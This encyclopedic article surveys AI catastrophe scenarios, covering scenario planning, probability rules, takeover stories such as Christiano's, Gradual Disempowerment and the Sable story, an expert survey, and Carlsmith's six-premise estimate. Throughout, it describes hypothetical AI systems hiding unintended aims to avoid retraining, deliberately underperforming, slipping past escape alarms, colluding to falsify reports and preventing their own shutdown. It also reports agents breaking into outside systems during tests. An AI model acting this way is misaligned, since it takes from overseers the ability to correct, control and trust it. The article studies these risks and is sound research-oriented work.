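# Scenarios of AI catastrophe: how they are built, how they are used, and whether they can be given probabilities

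## What a catastrophe scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

An AI catastrophe scenario is an account of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Researchers, forecasters, AI companies and governments write these scenarios. Some concern misuse, such as a terrorist group using an AI system to help design a weapon. Many others concern alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The worst of these end in takeover, where AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, or in existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

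The catastrophes described in AI scenarios have not happened, so there are no past cases to count, but people still attach probabilities to the scenarios. What such a probability means, if it means anything, depends first on the kind of statement it is attached to, but Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reported that futures scholars admit to considerable confusion about what a scenario is.

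In the sense that matters for AI, a scenario is a connected, internally consistent account of how events could unfold. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, an early text on the method, describes a "hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Someone can write a scenario without thinking it likely, whereas a forecaster says what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, and others can score the claim afterwards.

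### One danger, written four ways

A story about an AI system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it might go like this. A company trains an AI agent to run experiments in the company's laboratory. During training, the agent acquires an aim that its developers never intended, and it works out that they would retrain it if they knew. It therefore behaves impeccably and passes its tests, so the company lets it manage the computing clusters and then train its own successor. One weekend in August, copies of the agent lock out the administrators in four countries at once.

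That is a scenario, and nobody could score it as it stands. A forecaster would have to write something more like this: "Before 1 January 2031, a developer or a government institute will publish evidence that an AI system in commercial use concealed an unintended aim and prevented its own shutdown for at least 24 hours. Probability: 4%." The 4% is only for illustration. This forecast has a deadline, a threshold and somebody to settle the question. A common scoring method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who said 4% scores 0.0016 if nothing happens and 0.92 if the event occurs. Scores on a few hundred questions give a good deal of evidence about a forecaster's skill, but one score gives very little. The forecast also leaves out most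 of the story, including its ending. If that ending is human extinction, a forecast of it could not be scored after it came true, because nobody would be left to do so.

Safety researchers usually want a threat model instead, which describes how a particular harm would come about. The DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides it into a development model, which explains how people come to build the powerful system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 post by members of the company's safety team, describes both for a case very like the hidden-aims story. In its development model, companies scale up deep learning models and tune them with human feedback, and they need few further breakthroughs. In its risk model, training goes wrong through specification gaming, where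 the feedback itself rewards the wrong behaviour, or goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback is correct but the system competently pursues some other goal in new situations. Either fault may produce a system that makes plans, has the wrong goal and seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. The system deceives its overseers, who lack the tools to see inside it, and society responds too weakly to the warning signs.

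The model describes no dated events and gives no probability. The team asked which path would be the most likely if an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI had occurred, and said that the answer did not depend on how probable such a catastrophe is. A reader could therefore accept the model as the best available account and still think the danger remote. Some links in the model are also less certain than others. A reviewer who still endorsed the model later wrote that they remained uncertain whether the deception step would arise in systems built on large language models.

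A planner building a worst case starts by assuming a very damaging event, then asks how much harm it would do or what anyone could still do about it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces something close to this from an American terrorism insurance programme. The programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, in a light south-westerly wind. The exercise did not consider how likely the bomb was. For the hidden-aims system, the equivalent would be to assume that the agent already controls its maker's data centres and ask what a government could do in the next six hours.

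The word "plausible", which applies to all four versions, can describe the evidence for a danger rather than its probability, though it is easily read as "fairly probable". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use it to describe evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 empirical studies on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered the full capability and would carry over to real use. They rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", which refers to the quality and direction of the evidence, not to how likely the danger is. Several experiments had shown models faking compliance or scheming, but in artificial settings. The evidence also came from systems available up to mid-2025, which were a generation behind the most advanced systems by the time of publication.

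### Where scenario planning came from

People had been writing scenarios for decades before anyone applied them to AI. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, dates the practice to the years after the Second World War and credits Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, with refining it. SRI, a research institute in California, says in *Scenario planning* that many people trace the practice's origins to Kahn, and that SRI was among the first to turn it into a formal method for businesses and governments.

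The best-known business example is the oil company Shell, and the best-known account of it is by Pierre Wack, the planner who ran the work there. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how Shell had planned since 1965 with a six-year system built on single forecasts. Wack objected that forecasts are usually right, so managers come to rely on them, but they work only while tomorrow resembles today and fail at turning points, when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

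Wack's team knew Kahn's work and tried his approach first on France. They crossed two uncertainties (later methods combine many more), the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, to get four scenarios. These were tidy but didn't help anyone make decisions. Studying the oil producers one at a time, and asking what each would want, did help. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. By September 1972 the team was showing Shell's top management one family of scenarios in which supply broke down and prices jumped, and another in which this was somehow avoided.

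The disruption scenarios put the break in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. As forecasts they were wrong by about two years, yet they gave a very useful warning to a company deciding whether to order more tankers. By 1973 Wack's team regarded the price rise as certain and left open only its date, its size and the reactions to it. That amounts to a forecast without a date, so Harvard Business Review (2013) slightly overstates the difference when it says that scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about prediction. Wack was also reporting on his own success, and people rarely write up scenario exercises that prepared a company for events that never happened.

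The planners wanted to test a strategy against several futures instead of relying on one. Shell asked its larger operating companies to test their strategies against two of the disruption scenarios and one of the comfortable ones. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies the same idea to AI policy, arguing that governments preparing for AI emergencies cannot plan only for the most likely forecast and must prepare for a range of scenarios. It also finds about as much variation within one class of threat as between classes, so a plan that works in one loss-of-control scenario may fail in another.

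### Four uses that pull apart

People use scenarios to find dangers, test plans, persuade an audience and estimate a probability. Problems arise when someone writes a scenario for one of these purposes and someone else uses it for another.

Strange scenarios are useful for finding dangers. Hudson Institute warns analysts against keeping to the most probable or conventional behaviour, because events have often unfolded in ways that observers would have dismissed beforehand. A bad idea does little harm at this stage, since the next reader can reject it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, list scenario analysis among the techniques for identifying risks. They use other tools to judge how likely a risk is, such as the Delphi technique, which collects and pools experts' forecasts.

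Scenarios for testing a plan should strain it in different ways, and some useful ones may describe futures that their writers don't expect. In 1973 Wack's team at Shell wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil shock arrived 5 or 15 years late. The team considered both illusions, but wrote them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that didn't come. If three of the four scenarios in such a set end badly, that doesn't mean a bad outcome has a 75% probability, because the scenarios were chosen for variety.

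Shell's managers seemed appreciative in 1972, but in the following months Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He concluded that a scenario has no effect unless it connects with worries its audience already has. He also thought that every set should include one surprise-free future, even though such futures rarely happen, because managers who don't recognise their own outlook in the set will reject all of it. So an author may include a scenario to help persuade the audience, regardless of how likely the author thinks it is.

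Vivid detail also helps with persuasion, but it makes a scenario a poor basis for estimating a probability. In experiments on the conjunction fallacy, people rate a detailed story as more likely than a single claim it contains. An estimator needs a scenario with few, clearly defined steps, and some account of other ways the same outcome could come about. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group imagine catastrophes in rich causal detail and that insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses, with the two groups independent of each other.

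### Two rules of probability

Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it, because the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given that A has happened. That second factor, a conditional probability, is less than 1 unless B is certain to happen once A has.

The hidden-aims story could be divided into five steps: someone builds a capable enough agent, it acquires an unintended aim, it conceals the aim from every test, its makers hand it real power, and nobody manages to stop it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, every step is likely, but the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding the detail that the lockout falls on a weekend in August lowers the story's probability to below 1%, assuming all dates are equally likely, but doesn't make the danger any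 smaller.

The probability of a whole scenario depends on how likely each event is given that the earlier ones have happened. One of Shell's comfortable scenarios, which the planners nicknamed "three miracles", required enormous finds in every major oil province. Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30% chance on its own, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would succeed. If there were three provinces and the finds were independent, the joint chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If a single advance in drilling would open up all three, the joint chance could be as high as 30%, about eleven times greater.

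By contrast, a catastrophe that can happen in several ways is at least as likely as the most likely of those ways. Suppose hidden aims have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, and two other paths have a 5% chance each. The chance of at least one doing so is then between 10% and 20%, or about 19% if the paths are independent. The same rule applies to successive years. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, points out that a 1% chance of catastrophe every year adds up to roughly 63% over a century.

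So a critic who shows that one takeover story is far-fetched may reduce the total probability very little, because other paths remain. But many stories together add less to the total than they seem to if they all depend on the same premise. If every path requires AI systems to form long-term aims of their own, and the chance of that is 2%, the total cannot exceed 2%, however many stories are added.

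Safety engineers draw these rules as a fault tree, with AND gates for events that must all occur and OR gates for alternatives. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the large-scale use of such trees to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors. The method assumes that engineers can name in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues write that this assumption fits poorly for AI systems working in open-ended settings.

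### Deep uncertainty and the missing reference class

This predicament is called deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as the condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the main forces in a system are related, what probabilities to give the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. Researchers disagree on the first of these for the hidden-aims system, since they dispute whether ordinary training would produce such a system at all. Jackson and colleagues find similar disagreement across work on AI catastrophe, where people dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers that would go into them, and few methods exist for assigning those numbers.

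The economist Frank Knight described cases in which we can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI is in an even worse position, because we cannot complete the list. They contrast it with a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it.

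Forecasters normally start by choosing a reference class, a set of similar past events, and use its frequency as a first estimate for the new case. For a drug, they can count patients. Convergence Analysis observes that no such class exists for the arrival of AI that transforms the world, because humanity has never been through it. Forecasters can use a looser class, but there is more than one to choose from. No major technology has wiped out humanity so far, though nobody would be alive to report it if one had. When human societies of very unequal power have met, the weaker side has often lost control of its future. The two sides disagree about which of these AI resembles more, and nothing in the historical record settles the question.

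Forecasters have struggled even with AI questions that did resolve. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, in which predictions only narrowly beat chance and did worse than on the site's numerical questions in general. Another analysis, of different AI questions, rated the site's forecasts more favourably. Neither included forecasts of catastrophe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and calls for better methods of assessing it. For now, any probability given for catastrophic alignment failure is a judgement that is not based on a count of past cases, and people disagree about whether governments should act on such judgements.

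## Stories of AI takeover from 2019 to 2026 and how they are compared

In the best-known story of AI takeover, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any human and seizes control of a world that otherwise looks much like today's. Most readers remember this story from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought failure would probably look different. His 2019 post *What failure looks like* tells two stories in which people hand work over to AI systems for years before anything irreversible happens. Other researchers wrote variants, and by 2021 there were enough to need classifying.

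### Christiano's two stories

The first story starts from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps much less when the goal is for Bob to work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether he got it right. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it speeds up work on the first kind of goal more than the second.

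Companies, police forces and legislatures then give their AI systems measurable proxies for what people want, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. At first, improving the proxies also serves the real aims. Eventually the easiest way to improve the crime figures is to suppress complaints and hide police failures, so the systems do that. People notice and patch the rules, but the patches become so complicated that only other AI systems can manage them, and those systems also optimize for proxies. Some countries slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile most people are getting richer, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, since the change looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. In the end humans have no real say in where society goes. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and thought there might be no moment when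 everyone could agree that things had gone wrong.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he explained why people couldn't change their minds late in the process. Once society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", it has no other way to get it done, and the employees are powerful enough to prevent their own dismissal.

The second story begins in training, where developers search through a vast number of possible behaviours and keep whatever scores well. Some of the systems they find may seek influence. Such a system would perform well in order to be trusted with more, so its scores would look just like those of a system that shares its developers' aims. Developers who promote the systems that seem honest are then rewarding the appearance of honesty. Christiano said he did not know how often this would happen. One reason for worry is that influence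 would be useful for a wide range of goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to fake it. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

The influence-seeking systems spend years making themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money, but society keeps growing more dependent on AI until it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to break down. The breakdowns spread, and the influence-seekers no longer gain anything by cooperating with human institutions. They don't need a shared plan, because the same change in circumstances gives each of them the same reason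 to stop. Engineers can rebuild after an ordinary accident, but here they face capable systems that they cannot remove. Christiano also described a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

The first story requires only that society keep relying on bad measurements, and it can happen without any AI system having hidden aims. The second requires influence-seeking to arise in training and survive every attempt to remove it. Joseph Carlsmith later recast a similar story as a chain of premises and gave each a probability. Christiano expected the two problems to interact. He also thought very fast progress would make events more like the sudden story, with the same problems occurring inside one laboratory.

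### A takeover without any plotting

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the slow story into an argument about institutions. They claim that humanity could permanently lose control even if AI capabilities never jumped and no AI systems worked together to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

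If AI systems do people's work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers lose out to firms that replace them. Employers and students stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes replacing workers more attractive even before the machines are ready. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens political influence. Companies that gain from the change spend some of their money on shaping laws and public opinion, so each part of society becomes less able to correct the others.

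Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs, even though the economy is booming. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. It could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended, so solving the technical alignment problem would not be enough to prevent it.

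Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He makes the same criticism of Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself set off movements, countermovements and conflict that change the course of events.

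Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures on each institution spill over into the others, and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't. Christiano's first story also includes populist campaigns and countries that try to slow AI down. The slow stories therefore contain opposition, but it always loses, and the argument that it must lose depends heavily on competition. If the largest economies slowed down together, a country that held back would not fall behind in the same way. Conflict would not necessarily make anyone safer, since a war is one of the shocks that could set off Christiano's second story.

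### Sorting the stories

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven takeover stories and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and how alignment fails. They divided alignment failures into outer and inner misalignment, which roughly correspond to specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation in DeepMind's threat model. The police system that learns to reduce reported crime is outer misaligned because its developers trained it towards the wrong objective, while the influence-seekers are inner misaligned because they developed an objective of their own.

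The seven stories cover all four combinations of speed (fast or slow) and number (one dominant system or several), although a system that leaps ahead might be expected to have no rivals. In "Flash economy", by the researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide up the Earth to avoid fighting one another. Each maximises production in its own industry. For the first year people enjoy free housing and food, but by the second they depend on the machines and can no longer stop them. The systems then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In Daniel Kokotajlo's story, progress has no sudden jump, but one system buys more hardware, improves itself and slowly pulls ahead of the rest.

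| Story | Speed | Number of systems | How alignment fails | When people can no longer reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | After the system's leap in capability |
| Flash economy | Sudden, over months | Several | Outer: systems maximise production | By the second year |
| *What failure looks like*, first story | Gradual | Many | Outer: systems pursue measurable proxies | No single point |
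| *What failure looks like*, second story | Gradual, then a sudden collapse | Many | Inner: systems seek influence | Usually during a war, disaster or cyberattack |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual | Many | Perhaps not in any one system: institutions stop serving people | No single point |

The last row fits the scheme only loosely, because Clarke and Martin defined a takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require any single system to have such goals. A later classification, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), does cover this kind of story. It lists gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and non-linear, meaning that no single cause leads directly to the disaster. It marks three other dimensions, including the competence of the AI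 systems, as "variable", so a planner can learn fairly little from the label about what to watch for.

Clarke and Martin's variables matter in practice because the time available for a response depends on how alignment fails as well as on how fast AI improves. In Christiano's first story, the systems must keep the world looking good by a rich set of human measures. This is difficult, so they need to be very capable before people lose control. Clarke and Martin gave roughly even odds that these systems would leave some people alone. In the second story, the influence-seekers don't have to keep the world looking good once they can stop people taking back control, so the point of no return comes earlier.

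### What researchers believed in 2020

Clarke also worked with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett to survey researchers on which stories they found most likely. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% probability among a sudden takeover by one superintelligence, Christiano's two stories, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

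The median answer for each of the five named options was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The means were between 15% and 18%, with 25% for "other". Many respondents had strong opinions, but averaging cancelled them out, so the averages look much like the even split of 16.7% per option expected from people with no idea which story was right. Every option had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three options. For the superintelligence story, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The median respondent rated their confidence in their answers at only 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die.

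All these figures are probabilities conditional on an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Someone who put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% and gave Christiano's first story 16% would give the story a 1.6% chance of coming true.

Earlier surveys had gone to broader groups of AI specialists, and Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that sceptics may not have bothered to return them. The 2020 survey went only to people at safety and governance organisations and some independent researchers, many of whom had presumably chosen the work because they took the danger seriously. Its answers are also dated, since they predate both ChatGPT and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but two findings are still useful. First, 69% of respondents said their probability for the superintelligence story had fallen since they entered the field, although it had received far more attention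 than the others. Second, the most popular option was "other", which mostly stood for scenarios that nobody had written up publicly, so a list of published stories was a poor guide to what these researchers were worried about.

### Sable

In 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, brought the story of sudden takeover back to a wide audience. They argue that AI will kill everyone unless people stop its development soon, and a third of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The video channel AI in Context later made its own version and listed the changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

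In the book, a company called Galvanic trains Sable with a new method and gives it a large set of mathematical problems. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English. It runs on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and produces over a trillion of these lists. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think them all.

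Galvanic's precautions against escape worked on earlier models, but Sable's way of thinking changes so much during the run that an alarm fails to go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back because the proof would attract attention. It solves a few of the other problems, while thinking in a way meant to make Galvanic's next round of training strengthen the habits Sable wants to keep. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace a smaller model with one that suits them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts that, near the end, Sable releases a seemingly mild virus that causes cancers, knowing that people will turn to AI for the cure.

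Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events will go this way. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a note on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path from among the plausible ones. They find it entirely plausible that Galvanic would simply tell Sable to improve itself, but they thought a faster story would *feel* less plausible to readers. In other answers there, they explain that to give Sable a challenge they made Galvanic fairly careful, and that the ending is their best guess at what is physically possible. Because they chose at least part of the plot with readers in mind, its details are a poor guide to what they consider most likely.

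The video version reaches a similar ending by a different route. Its version of Sable reasons in words, works as many separate copies and retrains itself directly, which makes it more like existing language models. AI in Context made some of these changes for simplicity and others to show that a dangerous situation might not need a major technical breakthrough. The similar ending fits the book's claim that many paths lead to that outcome, but it is weak evidence for the claim because a story's writer chooses how it ends.

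### Predicting the end without the middle

The main argument for the book's conclusion doesn't depend on the plot. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare predicting a superintelligence to predicting a chess game against Stockfish, a program stronger than any human player. We can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but we can easily predict that it will win. They argue that the more capable an AI system acting in the real world is, the harder it becomes to predict its actions and the easier it becomes to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

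Yudkowsky had made the same argument about the world champion Garry Kasparov in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, which explained what the argument depends on. He could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew what Kasparov wanted and believed Kasparov was strong enough to get it. We know both things about Stockfish, because its only purpose is to win and we have records of many of its games. Nobody knows as much about a future superintelligence. To predict that it would kill everyone, we would need good reason to think that its aims leave no room for human survival and that its advantage over humanity would be as decisive as Stockfish's over an ordinary player. The size of the advantage matters even in chess, where a grandmaster who starts with an extra queen can beat a very strong engine. Humanity would also have a material advantage, because it would start with nearly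 all the factories, power stations and armies.

The analogy shows that someone can reasonably predict an outcome without knowing the path, but it doesn't supply the premises that would make this particular outcome predictable. A reader who gives the first premise a 50% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first is true, should give the outcome about 25%, plus any probability from other routes to extinction.

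### The trouble with being specific

Critics can say of any detailed takeover story that it won't happen like that. Christiano accepted this about his own work: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." The same objection applies to the Sable story and to *AI 2027*, which describes one future month by month. But if an author leaves out the details and says only that a smarter system would find some way to win, critics have nothing to check.

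Critics have attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book from both sides. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier finds it full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize, an AI company with a commercial interest in AI progress, complains that the book offers parables, analogies and a piece of fiction where readers would expect evidence.

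Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first kind of criticism by saying that Sable is only an example. The Argument reports that they take pains to make this clear, and that they argue a system more intelligent than anyone else would have many ways to win, including some that no human has thought of. This is a good answer about probability, since the other routes would remain even if Sable's were ruled out. However, it also means that the story can't count as evidence for the outcome, which the general argument has to support alone.

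The reply to the charge of untestability is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. Critics object that forecasts normally get worse the further ahead they look. Climate science is a fair counterexample, since researchers can say useful things about the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. But they have physical models checked against a long record of past temperatures, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence. The book's central claim is also falsifiable in principle, since it would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and humanity was still thriving decades later. But waiting for that result is a bad way to settle the matter if there is any real chance that the claim is true.

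A better test would look at premises that have consequences now. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that the book never establishes why a capable AI system must come to want things. In a later note, the reviewer described an Anthropic experiment that he thought counted against his own objection. Models graded transcripts after being told that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, and about 74% of their grades were positive. When positive grades led to punishment instead, and the models had no memory of the first task, the figure fell to 3%. The consequences for someone else evidently affected the models' judgement. That resembles a preference, though it is a long way from a lasting aim that conflicts with human survival, and people might well want an AI system to spare others from punishment.

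*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) turns this piecemeal approach into a method. It breaks a catastrophe into transitions: a hazardous process begins, it has effects in the world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and recovery fails too. Each transition needs its own argument, and evidence for one doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. The paper gives no probability of extinction. Applied to Sable, the method would separate the claim that a model might hide its abilities, which researchers can test today, from the claim that no group of people anywhere would survive, which they can't test.

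### How an event can separate the stories

Nobody can score a whole takeover story, but some stories give more reason than others to expect particular events along the way. The clearest case is warning shots, which are small or medium-sized accidents that come from alignment failures and alert people before it is too late.

There may be few warning shots, partly because a system with long-term aims might wait. Clarke and Martin imagined an AI system that runs a factory colluding with another that audits it to report revenue that doesn't exist. If the systems think only a few months ahead, they may try this and get caught. But if they can plan far ahead from the beginning, each can work out that somebody would probably discover the fraud, and that it would do better to behave until it is much more powerful. Sable hides its mathematical ability for much the same reason. Christiano gave a different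 reason to expect few warning shots, which is that society may never see a medium-sized failure if engineers are good at fixing small ones.

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. By Clarke and Martin's reasoning, this should lower confidence in any story in which all capable systems behave perfectly until they can take over. They wrote five years before these disclosures, so this is an extension of their argument.

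How much a public incident should lower confidence in the waiting story depends on which systems the story covers. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability that dangerous systems would all wait and 70% that some would misbehave openly. If a public incident by 2026 had a 10% chance under the first view and a 60% chance under the second, the incident should cut the reader's 30% to about 7%. If the waiting story covers only systems more capable than any that existed in 2026, and weaker ones would misbehave openly first, an incident might have a 50% chance under that story, and the 30% would fall only to about 26%. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who tell the waiting story should say beforehand which systems it covers. Otherwise they can say that the danger is real whether or not an incident occurs, because they can take a lack of incidents as a sign that the systems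 are hiding.

The incidents are less help in telling Christiano's two stories apart. His second story includes occasional serious failures before the final collapse. An agent that breaks into a computer system might be chasing a high score, as in the first story, or gaining access it could use for other ends, as in the second. Christiano saw no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. Investigators would need to know what the agents were trying to achieve and whether they behaved differently when they believed nobody was watching.

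The incidents are close to irrelevant to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the process Kulveit and colleagues describe can run to completion even if AI systems are perfectly obedient. Evidence for or against it would come from slower trends, such as changes in labour's share of American income, now near 60%, and in how much governments listen to workers once they no longer depend on them for revenue.

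## Carlsmith's estimate: a failure story as a chain of probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke a story much like Christiano's second one into six claims, all of which would have to be true for the story to end in catastrophe by 2070. He gave each claim a probability and multiplied them. Carlsmith was working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

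### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

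| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
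| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of Carlsmith's doubts concerned the second and third premises. On the second, he thought that collections of specialised tools might do much of the work that people expect to require a planning agent. He found the third much harder to judge. An unsafe system could get into use by pretending to be safe, but it would have to care whether its makers released it, and it would have to avoid detection by developers, whom he expected to watch for such deception. However, a company might also release a system it didn't fully trust because the system was very profitable or a rival was less cautious.

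The fourth premise requires people to respond badly to the smaller accidents Carlsmith expected to come first. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still falls far short of ending human control, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which he had come to think more likely. Treating the first two as certain and leaving the other four unchanged gives 9.9%, but he may have reasoned differently.

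These numbers are degrees of belief. Carlsmith didn't think he had worded the premises precisely enough for anyone to score them as forecasts. He published numbers anyway because he thought readers would learn even less about what he believed from a phrase like "significant risk", and because numbers make it easier to see where people disagree.

### Ten points either way

Few people could explain why they gave a claim like the third premise 40% rather than 50%. Yet adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises, while leaving the sixth at 95%, raises the product from 5.1% to about 12%. Subtracting ten points from each of the five lowers it to about 1.8%. The higher result is more than six times the lower one, although two people who gave these two sets of estimates would probably think they agreed on most things.

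A change of ten percentage points in a premise affects the final answer more when the premise's probability is low. Raising the third premise from 40% to 50% increases the final answer by a quarter, while raising the second from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth. Arguments about the third and fifth premises therefore deserve more attention than arguments about the second, which is whether companies will want to build these systems.

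When Carlsmith put his own low and high estimates into the chain, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He took this instability as a reason not to put much weight on his 5% figure. A reader who wants one number for a policy decision can't treat 5% as precise, although even 1% is high for a danger of this size.

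The separate probabilities are also useful because they commit Carlsmith to a view of what each new event would mean for the risk. By his original figures, if the first three premises were true and misaligned systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, the chance of existential catastrophe would be 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%. He said that if one of the premises turned out to be false, he would feel much less worried for at least the next half-century.

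### The multiple stage fallacy

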